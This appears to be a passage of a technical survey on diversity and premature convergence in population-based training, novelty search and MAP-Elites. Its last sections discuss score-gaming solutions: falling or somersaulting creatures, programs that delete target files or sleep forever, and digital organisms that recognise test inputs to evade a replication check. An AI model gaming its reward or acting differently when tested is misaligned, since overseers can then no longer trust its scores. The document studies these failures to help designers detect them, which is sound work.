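Dushatskiy and colleagues tested populations of 32 on three kinds of trade-off: precision against recall, accuracy against fairness, and accuracy against robustness to deliberately misleading images. They measured the area (or volume, with three scores) that each front covered above a fixed poor result. By this measure, MO-PBT outperformed random search, ordinary PBT on one score, PBT on combined scores, and MO-ASHA, a leading method that stops weak runs early, on every task. Ordinary PBT selecting only on fairness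 mostly produced inaccurate models. Because the measure depends on which poor result is chosen, they also checked how well the members were spread along each front. MO-PBT's spread was clearly better on two of the three kinds of task, but MO-ASHA's was slightly better on average for accuracy against fairness.

Adding scores weakens selection because more members are undominated. If the scores are independent, a population of 32 has on average about 4 undominated members with two scores, 9 with three and 15 with four. With three scores, this first front is larger than the top quarter of the population, so parents are chosen by the ranking within the front, which rewards spread and ignores quality. Larger populations help. Dushatskiy and colleagues found that going from 16 to 32 and then 64 members brought bigger gains with three scores than with two.

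A Pareto front also keeps gamed solutions. No member can dominate the one with the highest value on any single score, so a machine that gains distance by falling over stays on the front until an upright machine travels further. The other scores stop it from taking over the population, but the designer still has to choose one member from the front at the end.

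## Rewarding differences in behaviour

Fitness uniform selection treats two members as different when their scores differ, but members with equal scores can behave quite differently. Other methods record what each member does and favour or protect those that do something new. These methods help most when the score is *deceptive*, meaning that steadily improving it leads away from the goal.

### How a score deceives

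Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm would not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their everyday example is the finger trap, a tube that grips harder when someone pulls their fingers apart. To escape, the person must first push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse.

The same thing happens in a maze. Suppose a robot starts ten metres south of its goal and scores higher the shorter its final straight-line distance to the goal. A robot that drives straight at the goal hits a wall two metres short of it. The open route begins with six metres to the east, and a robot that has learned only that part finishes √(6² + 10²), or about 11.7 metres, from the goal. It scores worse than a robot that never moved, so selection discards it.

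The walkers' problem was milder, because with more training they would have outscored the hoppers. In the maze, a longer selection interval may not help, because if members train on the same score that is used to select them, training also steers them towards the wall.

### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's *novelty search* ignores the goal while searching and rewards members for behaving differently from everything it has seen. It works as follows:

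1. Each member acts, and the algorithm records a *behaviour description*, a list of numbers that summarises what the member did. In the maze, this is the robot's final position.
2. The algorithm finds the k nearest descriptions among the current population and an archive of past behaviours. The member's novelty is its average distance to them, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), where μ₁ to μₖ are those neighbours.
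3. If the novelty exceeds a threshold, the description joins the archive.
4. The members with the highest novelty become parents, and the algorithm mutates their copies.
5. The search stops when a member happens to reach the goal.

Suppose the behaviour description for the thirty-two machines is the distance travelled, k is 2, and the two machines nearest the toppler are hoppers that covered 1.6 and 1.5 metres. The toppler, at 2.0 metres, has a novelty of (0.4 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.45. A second toppler has the first as its nearest neighbour, so its novelty is (0 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.2. A third has a novelty of zero, although it scores as high as the first. Once a search has found the easy ways of falling, a machine has to stay upright for a while to do something new.

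The archive records earlier behaviours. Without it, a population could move to a new kind of behaviour, abandon it when it became common, and later return to it as if it were new.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot with six distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the goal. They used NEAT, an algorithm that starts with simple networks and gradually adds connections. One set of runs selected on closeness to the goal, one on novelty, and one on random numbers. All other settings were the same, and each run could test up to 250,000 networks.

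| Maze | Selecting on closeness to the goal | Random selection | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, with dead ends | 40 of 40 runs solved | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard, with more deceptive dead ends | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | not reported | 5 of 100 |

Novelty search solved the medium maze in 18,274 tests on average, while selection for closeness to the goal took 56,334. On the hard maze, selection for closeness did no better than chance.

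The hard maze suits novelty search because its outer walls limit where a robot can finish, and because the behaviour description, the robot's final position, also defines success. A search that keeps finding new final positions inside closed walls will probably reach the goal eventually. With two walls removed, robots could gain novelty by wandering into the empty space outside, and novelty search did no better than selecting for closeness to the goal. The hard maze result is strong evidence that a deceptive score can be worse than no score, but weaker evidence that novelty search would work on an open-ended task. In a second test, though, a two-legged robot walked significantly further with controllers evolved by novelty search than with controllers selected for walking.

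### MAP-Elites on a grid of nine cells

Novelty search alone does not reward improving a behaviour after finding it. *Quality-diversity* search looks for a collection of members that behave differently and each perform well for their kind of behaviour. The best-known such algorithm, MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*), divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps only the highest-scoring member in each, called its *elite*.

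For the thirty-two machines, a natural description is the share of time each foot touches the ground. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses it for this kind of task, and so does *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026). Dividing each foot's share into thirds gives nine cells. Suppose six of the ten hoppers use the left leg and four the right, and the toppler's feet leave the ground as it falls. The best machine of each kind then has about the following distance:

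| | Left foot down less than a third of the time | Left foot down a third to two thirds | Left foot down more than two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right foot down less than a third** | Toppler, 2.0 m | Left-leg hopper, 1.6 m | empty |
| **Right foot down a third to two thirds** | Right-leg hopper, 1.5 m | Walker, 1.4 m | empty |
| **Right foot down more than two thirds** | empty | empty | empty |

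The algorithm discards the other 28 machines and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a filled cell at random and copies its elite.
2. It mutates the copy.
3. It tests the copy, recording both its distance and its foot contact.
4. It puts the copy in the cell that matches its foot contact if that cell is empty or if the copy beats the elite already there. Otherwise it discards the copy.

If a mutated left-leg hopper starts using its right foot and covers 0.9 metres, it moves to the walkers' cell, where it loses to the 1.4-metre walker and is discarded. A mutated walker that shuffles 0.6 metres with both feet mostly on the ground has the lowest score of all, but it stays because its cell is empty. The toppler is the parent of a quarter of the copies at first and a ninth once every cell is full, whereas under truncation selection its copies filled the whole population in six selections.

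Protecting weak behaviours can also help find strong ones. Mouret and Clune evolved networks to recognise patterns on a small artificial retina, comparing MAP-Elites with an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling and a version of novelty search in which members compete on the score only with similar members. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells, with better solutions, and found the best single network. They traced the ancestors of a few elites and found that the lineages had crossed several regions of the grid, so a mediocre network of one type had often led to a good one of another. They call these results preliminary and say they will redo the experiments. *Time to Play* (2025) gives a similar account of Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, where quality-diversity search mainly finds behaviours that serve as stepping stones to faster running.

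An archive also provides alternatives when conditions change. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, used a simulator to build a grid of about 13,000 gaits for a six-legged robot, sorted by how long each leg touched the ground. They then damaged the real robot, for example by removing a leg. A standard hand-designed gait slowed to about 0.04 metres per second. The robot tried promising gaits from the grid and, in about a minute, typically found one at least three times faster.

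The number of cells grows quickly with the number of measurements. Five levels for each of six legs give 5⁶, or 15,625, cells. Cully and colleagues could fill most of them because testing a gait took only a short simulation, but in PBT every elite also needs training. Suppose the budget covers 32 full training runs, shared equally among the elites. With nine cells, each elite gets about three and a half runs. With 100 cells, each gets about a third of a run, and a walker improving at the steady rate assumed earlier would reach only 4.5 metres, less than a fully trained hopper. A PBT population should therefore have fewer cells than members.

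### Measuring the volume a population spans

Measuring novelty as an average distance has a weakness when a population is small. Two clusters that are far apart have a large average distance, even if the members of each cluster are almost identical. *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) proposes *Diversity via Determinants* (DvD), which measures the diversity of the whole population at once.

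The behaviour description is the list of actions that a member chooses in a sample of situations. The similarity between two members is exp(−d² / 2l²), where d is the distance between their lists and l sets the scale. Identical members have a similarity of 1, and very different members have a similarity near 0. The similarities form a table with one row and one column per member, and the population's diversity is the determinant of that table. The determinant measures the volume that the members' behaviours span. It is 1 if all the members are completely different and 0 if any two are identical.

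With three members and l = 1, the two measures can disagree:

| Population | Average distance between members | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Two near-copies (similarity 0.99) and one member 5 units away | 3.4 | 0.02 |
| Three members with a similarity of 0.5 to one another | 1.2 | 0.50 |

Average distance favours the first population, where one member is almost redundant. The determinant favours the second.

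Members then train on the sum of their scores plus λ times the determinant, where λ sets the weight on diversity. DvD switches λ between 0 and 0.5 during the run. It counts how often each value was followed by a higher score, samples a plausible success rate for each value from those counts, and uses the value with the higher sampled rate. DvD therefore mostly sets λ to 0 when diversity isn't helping.

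Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the method in several settings:

- **A wall between the agent and its goal.** DvD with five members got round the wall in all ten runs. A standard evolutionary method and a version with a novelty bonus both got stuck at the wall.
- **Tasks where one good solution is enough.** On four standard control tasks, DvD scored about as well as the method without diversity, or slightly worse, except on a walking task with a deceptive trap, where it scored higher. The novelty-bonus method failed to train on all four.
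- **A fixed amount of diversity.** Keeping λ at 0.5 throughout did worse than adjusting it on every task tested.
- **A simulated humanoid.** After a million steps of experience, the median best score was 6,091 with DvD, 5,654 for five agents without the diversity term and 5,727 for a single agent, over seven runs each.

The humanoid's score is a proxy with a known flaw. The robot earns five points for every time step it stays up, so standing still for a whole trial earns about 5,000. Subtracting that amount leaves 1,091 for DvD, against 654 and 727, which is a larger relative advantage than the raw scores show. The differences were statistically significant, but seven runs on one task are limited evidence.

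The method for adjusting λ has a weakness here because it uses the score to judge whether diversity is useful. If a gamed solution raises the score quickly when λ is 0, the method will tend to stop rewarding diversity when it would be most useful.

DvD also does not fit easily into the 2017 PBT loop, because its members never copy one another. In PBT, each copy starts out behaving exactly like its parent, so the determinant is zero right after every selection. A designer could combine the two by measuring the determinant just before each selection, when the copies have had time to diverge.

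### Novelty Pulsation in evolutionary PBT

Shahrzad, Hodjat and colleagues introduced *novelty pulsation*, which switches the reward for novelty on and off at regular intervals, in *Enhanced Optimization with Composite Objectives and Novelty Pulsation* (2019). They tested it on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that sort any list of a given length. Finding the smallest network is deceptive, because improving one may first require making it larger or letting it sort some lists wrongly. Pulsation found the best-known networks significantly faster than rewarding novelty all the time, and it found a 20-input network with 91 comparisons, one fewer than the previous record. It also evolved share-trading programs that did significantly better on market data the search had not used.

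*Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training* (Liang, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) added selection for novel behaviour to PBT. Its algorithm, EPBT, trains 40 image classifiers and keeps 20 unchanged at each selection. For five selections in a row, it keeps the 20 with the highest scores. For the next five, it shortlists the top 30 by score and keeps the 20 most novel of those, skipping near-duplicates. EPBT represents a network's behaviour by which of 400 validation images it classifies correctly, so two networks with the same accuracy count as different if they misclassify different images.

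This description rewards errors as well as variety. Two networks that are each 90% accurate can disagree on at most 80 of the 400 images. A network with 50% accuracy must disagree with a 90% network on at least 160, so it looks more novel because it is less accurate. The shortlist reduces this problem, but it removes only the lowest-scoring quarter of the population.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, EPBT reached an average test accuracy of 92.79% over five runs, compared with 91.53% for ordinary PBT and 92.42% for a single network with a hand-designed learning-rate schedule. On larger networks, EPBT beat a single network by only 0.07 to 0.20 percentage points and used 40 times as much computing.

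The comparison between EPBT and ordinary PBT doesn't isolate the effect of Novelty Pulsation, because EPBT also used crossover, evolved the loss function that each network trained on, adjusted a hand-designed learning-rate schedule, and trained networks partly on the predictions of the best member. Liang and colleagues report no run with only the pulsation removed, so its share of the gain is unknown.

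### What counts as a difference

All these methods depend on how behaviour is described. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) notes that reinforcement learning has no consistent definition of diversity, and *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2026) says that expert users choose the behaviour descriptions in MAP-Elites.

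A description can treat different behaviours as the same. When Lehman and Stanley used closeness to the goal as the description, which makes novelty search similar to fitness uniform selection, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Robots at the same distance from the goal counted as identical, even if one was at a dead end and the other was on the right path, and this hid the stepping stones. Lower precision did much less harm, because it grouped only nearby positions and so preserved the stepping stones. In the worst case they tried, a grid of four by four squares, the search was about three times slower but still solved the maze far more reliably than selecting on closeness.

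A description can also make similar behaviours look different. If the 32 machines were described by the exact angle of each ankle, 32 slightly different hoppers would look like a varied population. Comparing network weights has the same problem, and it can also hide real differences in behaviour. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argue in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that elites that behave very differently may have similar parameters, because good solutions often have much in common.

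Extra detail is not always harmful. Recording the robot's position 200 times during a trial, instead of once at the end, did not significantly slow novelty search in the closed maze. Lehman and Stanley credit this partly to NEAT, which tries simple networks first. The six-legged robot adapted about as well when Cully and colleagues described its gaits by six measurements drawn at random from 63. All 63 were sensible measurements of a walking robot, so this result doesn't show that any description would work.

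Even with a good description of behaviour, searching for novelty wastes effort, because most new behaviours are useless. Shahrzad and colleagues group the solutions by how they combine novelty with the score. A search can add novelty to the score, treat the two as separate objectives, collect varied members first and then select on the score, or admit new behaviours only if they reach a minimum score. EPBT's shortlist uses the last method. MAP-Elites makes members compete on the score only within their cell, which wastes less effort than pure novelty search but still spends effort on every cell.

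For program evolution and language models, the description usually has to capture a strategy expressed in text. *EliteReplay* (2026) uses MAP-Elites in the post-training of language models to collect different correct solutions to the same questions. Eight rounds of mutation raised the number of filled cells from 1,132 to 2,708. Pairs of solutions to the same question had different program structures in 66.2% of cases, compared with 45.5% for plain repeated sampling with the same number of attempts, 72,000. As with Gurkan and colleagues' skeletons, a different structure doesn't guarantee a different method.

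On BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, raising the weight of these archived solutions in training from 0.02 to 0.15 slightly lowered the share of questions answered correctly at the first attempt, from 53.4% to 50.3%. The share answered correctly at least once in 128 attempts stayed between 73.1% and 74.8%. Diversity therefore seems more useful for a search that can make and check many attempts than for one that needs a single good answer.

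### Gamed solutions in an archive

An archive limits how far a gamed solution can spread. The toppling machine has the highest score in the grid of nine cells, but it can take over only the cell for machines whose feet are mostly off the ground. The walkers stay in their own cells and can keep training until their advantage shows.

This protection fails if a gamed solution lands in the same cell as a genuine one. Suppose a mutated walker takes ordinary steps for most of the ten seconds, then throws itself forward and covers 2.4 metres in total. Its feet touch the ground about as often as a genuine walker's, so it replaces the 1.4-metre walker in a single comparison. In a normal population, the genuine walkers would at least have survived a few selections. Recording whether each machine is still upright at the end would separate the two, but the designer has to think of that measurement before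 the loophole appears or notice the loophole in time.

An archive can also gather more kinds of gamed solution than an ordinary run. Any member can fill an empty cell, so machines that fall sideways, slide or roll could each occupy their own cell for the whole run. Variety in the archive therefore does not show that its solutions are legitimate. Novelty search has the same problem, since it may keep rewarding strange movements caused by a simulator fault as new behaviour.

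Noise also distorts selection in MAP-Elites, because the algorithm keeps the highest score ever recorded in each cell, a rule that *Extract-QD Framework* (2025) examines for noisy problems. If 100 equally good walkers pass through a cell and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the elite's recorded score is on average about 0.5 metres too high. A walker that is really 0.3 metres better would replace it only about one time in six. Re-scoring the elite before each comparison removes most of this overestimate.

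Since the score decides which members enter the archive, it is a poor measure of the whole archive's quality. *DEI* (2026) avoids this problem in a search for programs that fight one another in a shared computer memory. The fitness that places a program in a cell changes between iterations, so the study measures quality separately, against a fixed set of human-written programs that the search never used. The designer of the walking machines could similarly run each elite in a one-minute trial and watch a recording of it. This would take at most nine trials, since each cell holds one machine, and the toppler's recording would show it lying on the ground at the end.

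## Checking whether a run has converged too early

Islands, archives and long selection intervals slow the loss of strategies but don't guarantee that a particular run has kept several. Five measurements taken during training show whether a population has collapsed onto one strategy. Judging whether it collapsed too early also requires comparing the run with others.

### Counting founders

The first check needs only a log. The designer numbers each starting member, gives every copy its parent's number, and counts how many different numbers remain.

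In the following invented run of 32 members, each member of the bottom quarter copies a different member of the top quarter at each selection.

| Selections | Founders left | Largest family | Chance that two random members share a founder | The same chance if scores were pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 24 | 2 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 18 | 4 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 12% | 4.8% |
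| 4 | 5 | 14 | 27% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 4 | 22 | 51% | 7.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 30 | 88% | 9.3% |

Each selection creates eight parent-copy pairs among the 496 possible pairs of members, so chance alone adds about 1.6 percentage points per selection. By the third selection, the run's figure is two and a half times the figure expected by chance.

That is the time to act, because the largest family now has eight members, as many as there are parents, and could supply every copy from then on. In this run, it supplies every copy at the fifth selection. An alarm set at half the population would go off only after that selection, with four families left instead of eleven. The response is to pause copying, save the best member of each of the eleven families, and run the slower checks described below.

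The designer has to count behaviours as well as founders, because separate founders may behave alike. In the example with 32 walkers, 16 founders remain after two selections, but only five machines still walk. The topplers become a family of eight at the third selection, just as the last walkers disappear, so an alarm based on founders would come too late.

Descendants of one founder can differ greatly after long separate training. In each family tree that Jaderberg and colleagues drew, the final population descended from a single founder, and those runs beat their baselines. *Inheritance-Based Diversity Measures for Explicit Convergence Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Gabor, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2018) proposes a finer measure, *genealogical diversity*, which counts the steps between two members in the family tree and gives unrelated members a fixed maximum distance. Comparing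 each member with five others drawn at random worked almost as well as comparing it with the whole population, which saves time when populations are large. For PBT, the number of selections since two lines split is probably more useful than the number of steps between them, because it shows how long they have trained apart.

### The spread of settings

The next check is to plot every member's hyperparameters over time on a logarithmic scale. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, learning rates started anywhere in a hundredfold range. If such a range shrinks to a narrow band that keeps falling, hyperparameter collapse is likely.

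A narrow range of hyperparameters can also be the right one. In the image-generator runs by Jaderberg and colleagues, the learning rates and the scores both levelled off about halfway through training, but the population still clearly beat the best hand-designed schedule.

Mutation can spread hyperparameters widely even among members descended from one ancestor, so a wide range of values doesn't prove that the population is diverse. With mutation factors of 0.8 and 1.25, two descendants of one member can have learning rates up to about 15 times apart after six rounds of selection and mutation.

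### Distances between weights and between texts

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* measures the average distance between two members' weights, divided by the number of weights so that networks of different sizes are comparable. For solutions written as strings, the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Another measure is the number of positions at which the population still varies. If that number is 10, a genetic algorithm without mutation can reach at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different strings, according to a result that *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (2015) restates from Leung and colleagues.

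The distance between members of a population can fall while the score rises. *Accelerated co-design of robots through morphological pretraining* (2025) evolved robot bodies that shared one pretrained neural controller. The average Hamming distance between designs rose briefly, then declined as performance improved. Eventually it became easier to replace the worst designs with slightly altered copies of the best than to find new designs that worked better. Retraining the controller for the current population in each generation reversed the decline, even though the selection rule did not reward diversity.

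For neural networks, the trend in the distance between members' weights is more informative than its size, because networks with very different weights can compute the same thing. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* uses another check, which is to average all the members' weights into one network and score it. On most of its tasks, the genetic algorithm's members were clustered so tightly that the average network scored as well as the best member. On MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, the average network got the lowest possible score in half the runs, while the best member reached the goal. An average network that matches the best member is good evidence that the population has settled around one solution. A low score for the average network is weaker evidence of diversity, because networks that do the same thing with different weights can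 also average badly.

### Why many texts can hide one behaviour

A program's text contains many choices that don't affect what it does. There are 30,240 ways to name five variables from a list of ten, all with identical results. A program can also contain lines that never run, or find the largest number in a list by sorting it instead of scanning it. Similarly, reordering the 16 units in a neural network's hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the output, and there are about 21 trillion possible orders.

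Language models readily produce programs that differ in text but share a structure. In experiments by Gurkan and colleagues, one request kept chains to fewer than two program structures on average but still produced 52 different programs. They also cite *Digital Red Queen*, a study of programs evolved to compete with one another, which found that the programs' behaviour converged but their text did not.

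Conversely, changing a single "less than" to "greater than" barely alters a program's text but can reverse what it does. Text distance is therefore useful mainly for finding exact or near-exact duplicates. Measures based on a neural model of code, such as CodeBERT, should handle renamed variables better, but they still compare representations of the code rather than the programs' results.

### Behaviour on fixed inputs

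The most direct check is to give every member the same inputs and compare their behavior. The designer chooses a few hundred situations before the run and keeps them fixed. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* measures how often two members choose different actions in the same states or, when actions are continuous, how far apart those actions are. Programs can be compared by their outputs on a fixed set of test cases.

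A disagreement rate of 5% means little alone, but it suggests collapse if the starting members disagreed 40% of the time and members from two separate runs disagree with each other 30% of the time. As with the determinant, the designer should measure the rate just before a selection. Checking each pair's rate as well as the average helps to spot tight clusters.

In a population with islands, the designer can compare distances between members of the same island with distances between members of different islands. *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026) did this with 50 programs from each of ten islands. If the distance between islands falls to the distance within them, the islands have merged into one population.

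The inputs used to compare members can hide differences between them. A hopper and a walker may move identically while lying on the ground, so inputs recorded only in early training could miss the difference. Inputs recorded only from the current leader leave out places that only other strategies reach. A mixture from several members and several stages of training is safer. Low diversity doesn't always go with poor results. The PBT learners in *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* lost their diversity early, yet they had the best balance between learning new tasks and remembering old ones in eight settings, more than any other reinforcement-learning method in the comparison.

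### Best score against mean score

The last check within a run is to track the gap between the population's best and mean scores. When copies of one member fill the population, the gap shrinks and both scores level off.

Noise keeps the gap between the best and mean scores from closing completely. Among 32 identical members, the best score is on average about 2.1 standard deviations of the noise above the mean, or about 0.4 metres for the walkers, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. A gap of zero can also mean that learning has not begun. On MountainCar, every policy that never reaches the goal gets the same score, however different its actions.

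A flat best score doesn't show that a search is finished. In *MadEvolve*, Li, Zang and Münchmeyer (2026) used language models to evolve programs for analysing cosmological data. In one run, the best score rose quickly for 100 generations and slowly for several hundred more, then jumped at around generation 600 to 650. In another, almost all the improvement came by generation 52, and nearly 300 further generations added less than 0.4%. Someone watching only the scores could not have told these runs apart at generation 300.

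### Comparing with other runs

Three outside tests help to separate premature convergence from the proper kind.

**Independent runs on equal compute.** The sizing procedure already calls for learners that never copy, and these can also be used to check for early convergence if they train for as long as the population. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* treats a population's loss to such learners as a clear sign of greedy selection. Even one learner can reveal a failure. On Walker2D, a single agent with default settings scored 4,261 after a billion steps, while the best of 32 PBT agents scored 3,870, although together they used 32 times as much training. A win for the population is weaker evidence that it avoided early convergence, because the independent learners may be stuck in the same place.

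A run with selection turned off helps to find the cause of a collapse. In program evolution, this means accepting every valid mutation, as Gurkan and colleagues did. For most of their requests, the number of new programs levelled off within 50 to 100 steps, so the test takes few calls to the language model, and it needs no scoring. If variety disappears here too, weaker selection is unlikely to fix the problem, and the designer should change the request or the model. In PBT, turning selection off leaves independent learners, so the designer can instead rank members by random numbers and copy as usual. This measures how much of the loss is drift, as in the last column of the founder table.

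One check is to restart the search from different founders. If the second run ends with a higher score, the first either settled on a worse strategy or had not finished searching. Li and colleagues ran a search from a standard algorithm for reconstructing the early universe's matter distribution, and it ended at a score of 0.924 after 1,165 generations. A second search, from a stronger published algorithm, reached 0.959 in 386 generations. The first search had not rediscovered the stronger algorithm. However, the second started at 0.933, already above the first one's final score, so the result does not show that the first search could have reached the better solution by itself.

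Each restart that ends no higher than the original run adds only a little evidence that the run converged properly. If three restarts all fail to find something better, the chance of success per restart could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. After ten failures, the upper limit is 26%.

### MadEvolve's trial runs

*MadEvolve* keeps programs on five islands and, by default, sends the best tenth of each island's programs to its neighbour every five generations. It also keeps a grid of differing programs and an archive of top scorers. Even so, several early runs, done before the full runs, ended with every island holding nearly identical programs, and continuing them brought less and less improvement.

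The default settings may let a leading program spread quickly across the islands. The reported runs propose one program per generation. If the migration interval counts the same generations, each island gets about one new program between migrations, and a leading program can travel round the ring of five islands in about 20 generations. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in a circle-packing search, where frequent migration turned two pools of programs into one population. Another method in that comparison kept its two pools separate, but one remained a tight cluster of low-scoring programs.

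Li and colleagues responded by adjusting the migration interval, the share of programs that migrate, how strongly the system explores among its language models, and the mix of small edits and complete rewrites. They found that trial runs of 30 to 50 generations were enough to detect either this collapse or excessive exploration before a full run. Such a trial is 3% to 4% as long as their longest run, or 13% to 21% as long as their shortest. They don't report how many runs collapsed or how similar the programs were, so this is practical advice rather than a controlled result. A short trial also can't reveal a collapse that starts later, such as after a strong program appears.

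### Repairs and what they cost

When the checks suggest that a run has converged too early, the possible repairs differ in whether they can recover a lost strategy and in how much training they discard.

| Repair | Can it recover a lost strategy? | Progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lower selection pressure | No, it only slows further loss | None, but weak members last longer |
| Longer selection intervals | Only if training finds it again | None, but early progress slows |
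| Fresh members | Yes, if selection spares them long enough | Whatever the replaced members had learned |
| Partial restart | Yes, if new members find it | Most of the training of the restarted members |
| Return to an earlier archive | Yes, if the archive contains it | All training since the archive was saved |

Longer intervals have the best evidence, from the comparison of four fixed intervals in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*. But that experiment used the longer interval from the start, so it is stronger evidence that longer intervals prevent premature convergence than that they rescue a run that has already converged. The case for lower selection pressure is mainly theoretical. Li and colleagues found that favouring the best programs too strongly led to premature convergence, and that too much exploration wasted the budget on broken programs, but they report no figures.

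Adding random newcomers is standard in genetic algorithms, and Gabor and colleagues built it into every algorithm they tested. This is harder in PBT, because an untrained newcomer ranks last and selection soon overwrites it. Suppose hoppers have filled the population halfway through training. At the rates assumed earlier, a new walker needs another 42% of the full training time to catch them, so it has to stay on a separate island until then. It would finish at 6.5 metres against the hoppers' 6.0, but a walker started after 55% of training would finish behind them. Jaderberg and colleagues describe a milder option, redrawing some copied settings from their original range. This keeps the weights, so it can undo hyperparameter collapse but does not directly bring back a lost strategy.

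The same deadline applies to restarts from random weights. Chebykin and colleagues relax it by starting half the members from shrunken, noisy copies of good weights, which keep some of what earlier members learned.

An archive can restore diversity only if the rule for saving members keeps them varied. When *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* restored the 16 highest scorers so far, those members soon all shared one local optimum on the Humanoid task. An archive with one member per family or behaviour avoids this. In the invented run, a designer who noticed the collapse at the sixth selection and went back to the third would lose three intervals, or 15% of training if selection happens every 5% of training. Putting the saved members on a new island and leaving the current leaders on theirs preserves the leaders' progress.

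The evidence for maintaining diversity is stronger than the evidence for restoring it. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* tested a genetic algorithm on DeepSea, a grid in which only one path earns a reward and the actions needed to follow that path change from task to task. With a reward for novel behaviour, the algorithm found the new path after 57% of the changes, compared with 11% without it. The networks had about 2,600 weights and learned by mutation alone, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to PBT.

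## Finding and removing solutions that game the score

Restoring diversity does little good if the strategy that took over was gaming the score, because the restored population is still selected on the same score and can find the same loophole again. The designer has to recognise the strategy that games the score, close the loophole and remove its effects from the run.

### How likely a run is to find a loophole

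Suppose one altered copy in 10,000 hits a loophole, and a population of 32 makes eight copies at each selection. A run of 1,000 selections makes 8,000 altered copies, so the chance that at least one of them hits the loophole is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^8,000 = 0.55

If a member that exploits a loophole has the highest score, its descendants fill the population in one takeover time, which is six selections when truncation replaces the bottom quarter with copies of the top quarter. Truncation never overwrites the top member, so chance can't remove the loophole once a member using it leads. Two-member tournaments lose a new leader by chance about one time in five. The table shows results for other settings.

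| Run | Altered copies | Chance of finding the loophole | Selections until takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 members, eight copies per selection | 8,000 | 0.55 | 6 |
| Three copies per selection instead of eight | 3,000 | 0.26 | 12 |
| A tenth as many selections | 800 | 0.08 | 6 |
| Ten times as many members | 80,000 | over 0.999 | 10 |

The gentler settings look safer only because they try fewer changes. A run with three copies per selection needs 2,667 selections to try 8,000 changes, and by then its chance of finding the loophole is also 0.55. In program evolution, making fewer copies also produces fewer real improvements. This model leaves out the training between selections in PBT, which can also find loopholes. The choice of settings therefore mostly affects how soon gaming wins and seldom whether it does.

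The main exception is a loophole with a limited score, such as toppling, which the walkers outscore if the selection interval is long enough. No setting helps against a loophole that earns the maximum score, because no genuine solution can score higher.

Short trials rarely reveal a loophole. A trial of 50 selections makes 400 copies and has only a 4% chance of revealing this one. Trial runs like MadEvolve's can detect early collapse, but they therefore provide little evidence about gaming. Even a full run of 8,000 copies without a gamed solution shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of gamed solutions is below about one in 2,700 copies.

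### Cases from digital evolution

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them, chosen from 90 submissions. The collection favours good stories, so it shows how scores fail but not how often. From experience, though, the contributors think the most common surprise is a score that selects something other than what the researchers intended.

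The toppling machine has a real counterpart. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks and scored them by their average speed over the ground in ten simulated seconds. The bodies became tall and rigid and fell over, and some somersaulted to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each body settle before he began to measure its movement. Other cases from the collection follow the same pattern:

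| What the researchers wanted | What scored well | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A program that sorts numbers | One that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted | A changed score or a ban on the behaviour |
| Output that matches a stored target | A program that deleted the target files | The same |
| Programs that use little processor time | Programs that slept forever | The same |
| Networks that learn which food is poisonous | Networks that ate every second item, because food and poison alternated | Random order |
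| Soft robots that move well | Tiny bodies that sank into the ground and bounced out | A minimum size, more damping and finer time steps |

The first repair to a score does not always work. Peter Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and scored the greatest height that the centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. The new winners were heavy blocks on top of a long pole, which fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air. This improved the jump score nearly tenfold. Krcah found the cause by watching them. William Punch's team searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms and got one with all the atoms at a single point. After physicists corrected the energy model, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the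 collaboration.

Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates still rose because the test always used the same inputs, and organisms that stopped replicating when they received those inputs passed. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but organisms that performed the useful tasks only some of the time could still pass by chance and replicate faster afterwards. On his third attempt, he succeeded by tracking replication rates along each family line in the main environment and removing any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors.

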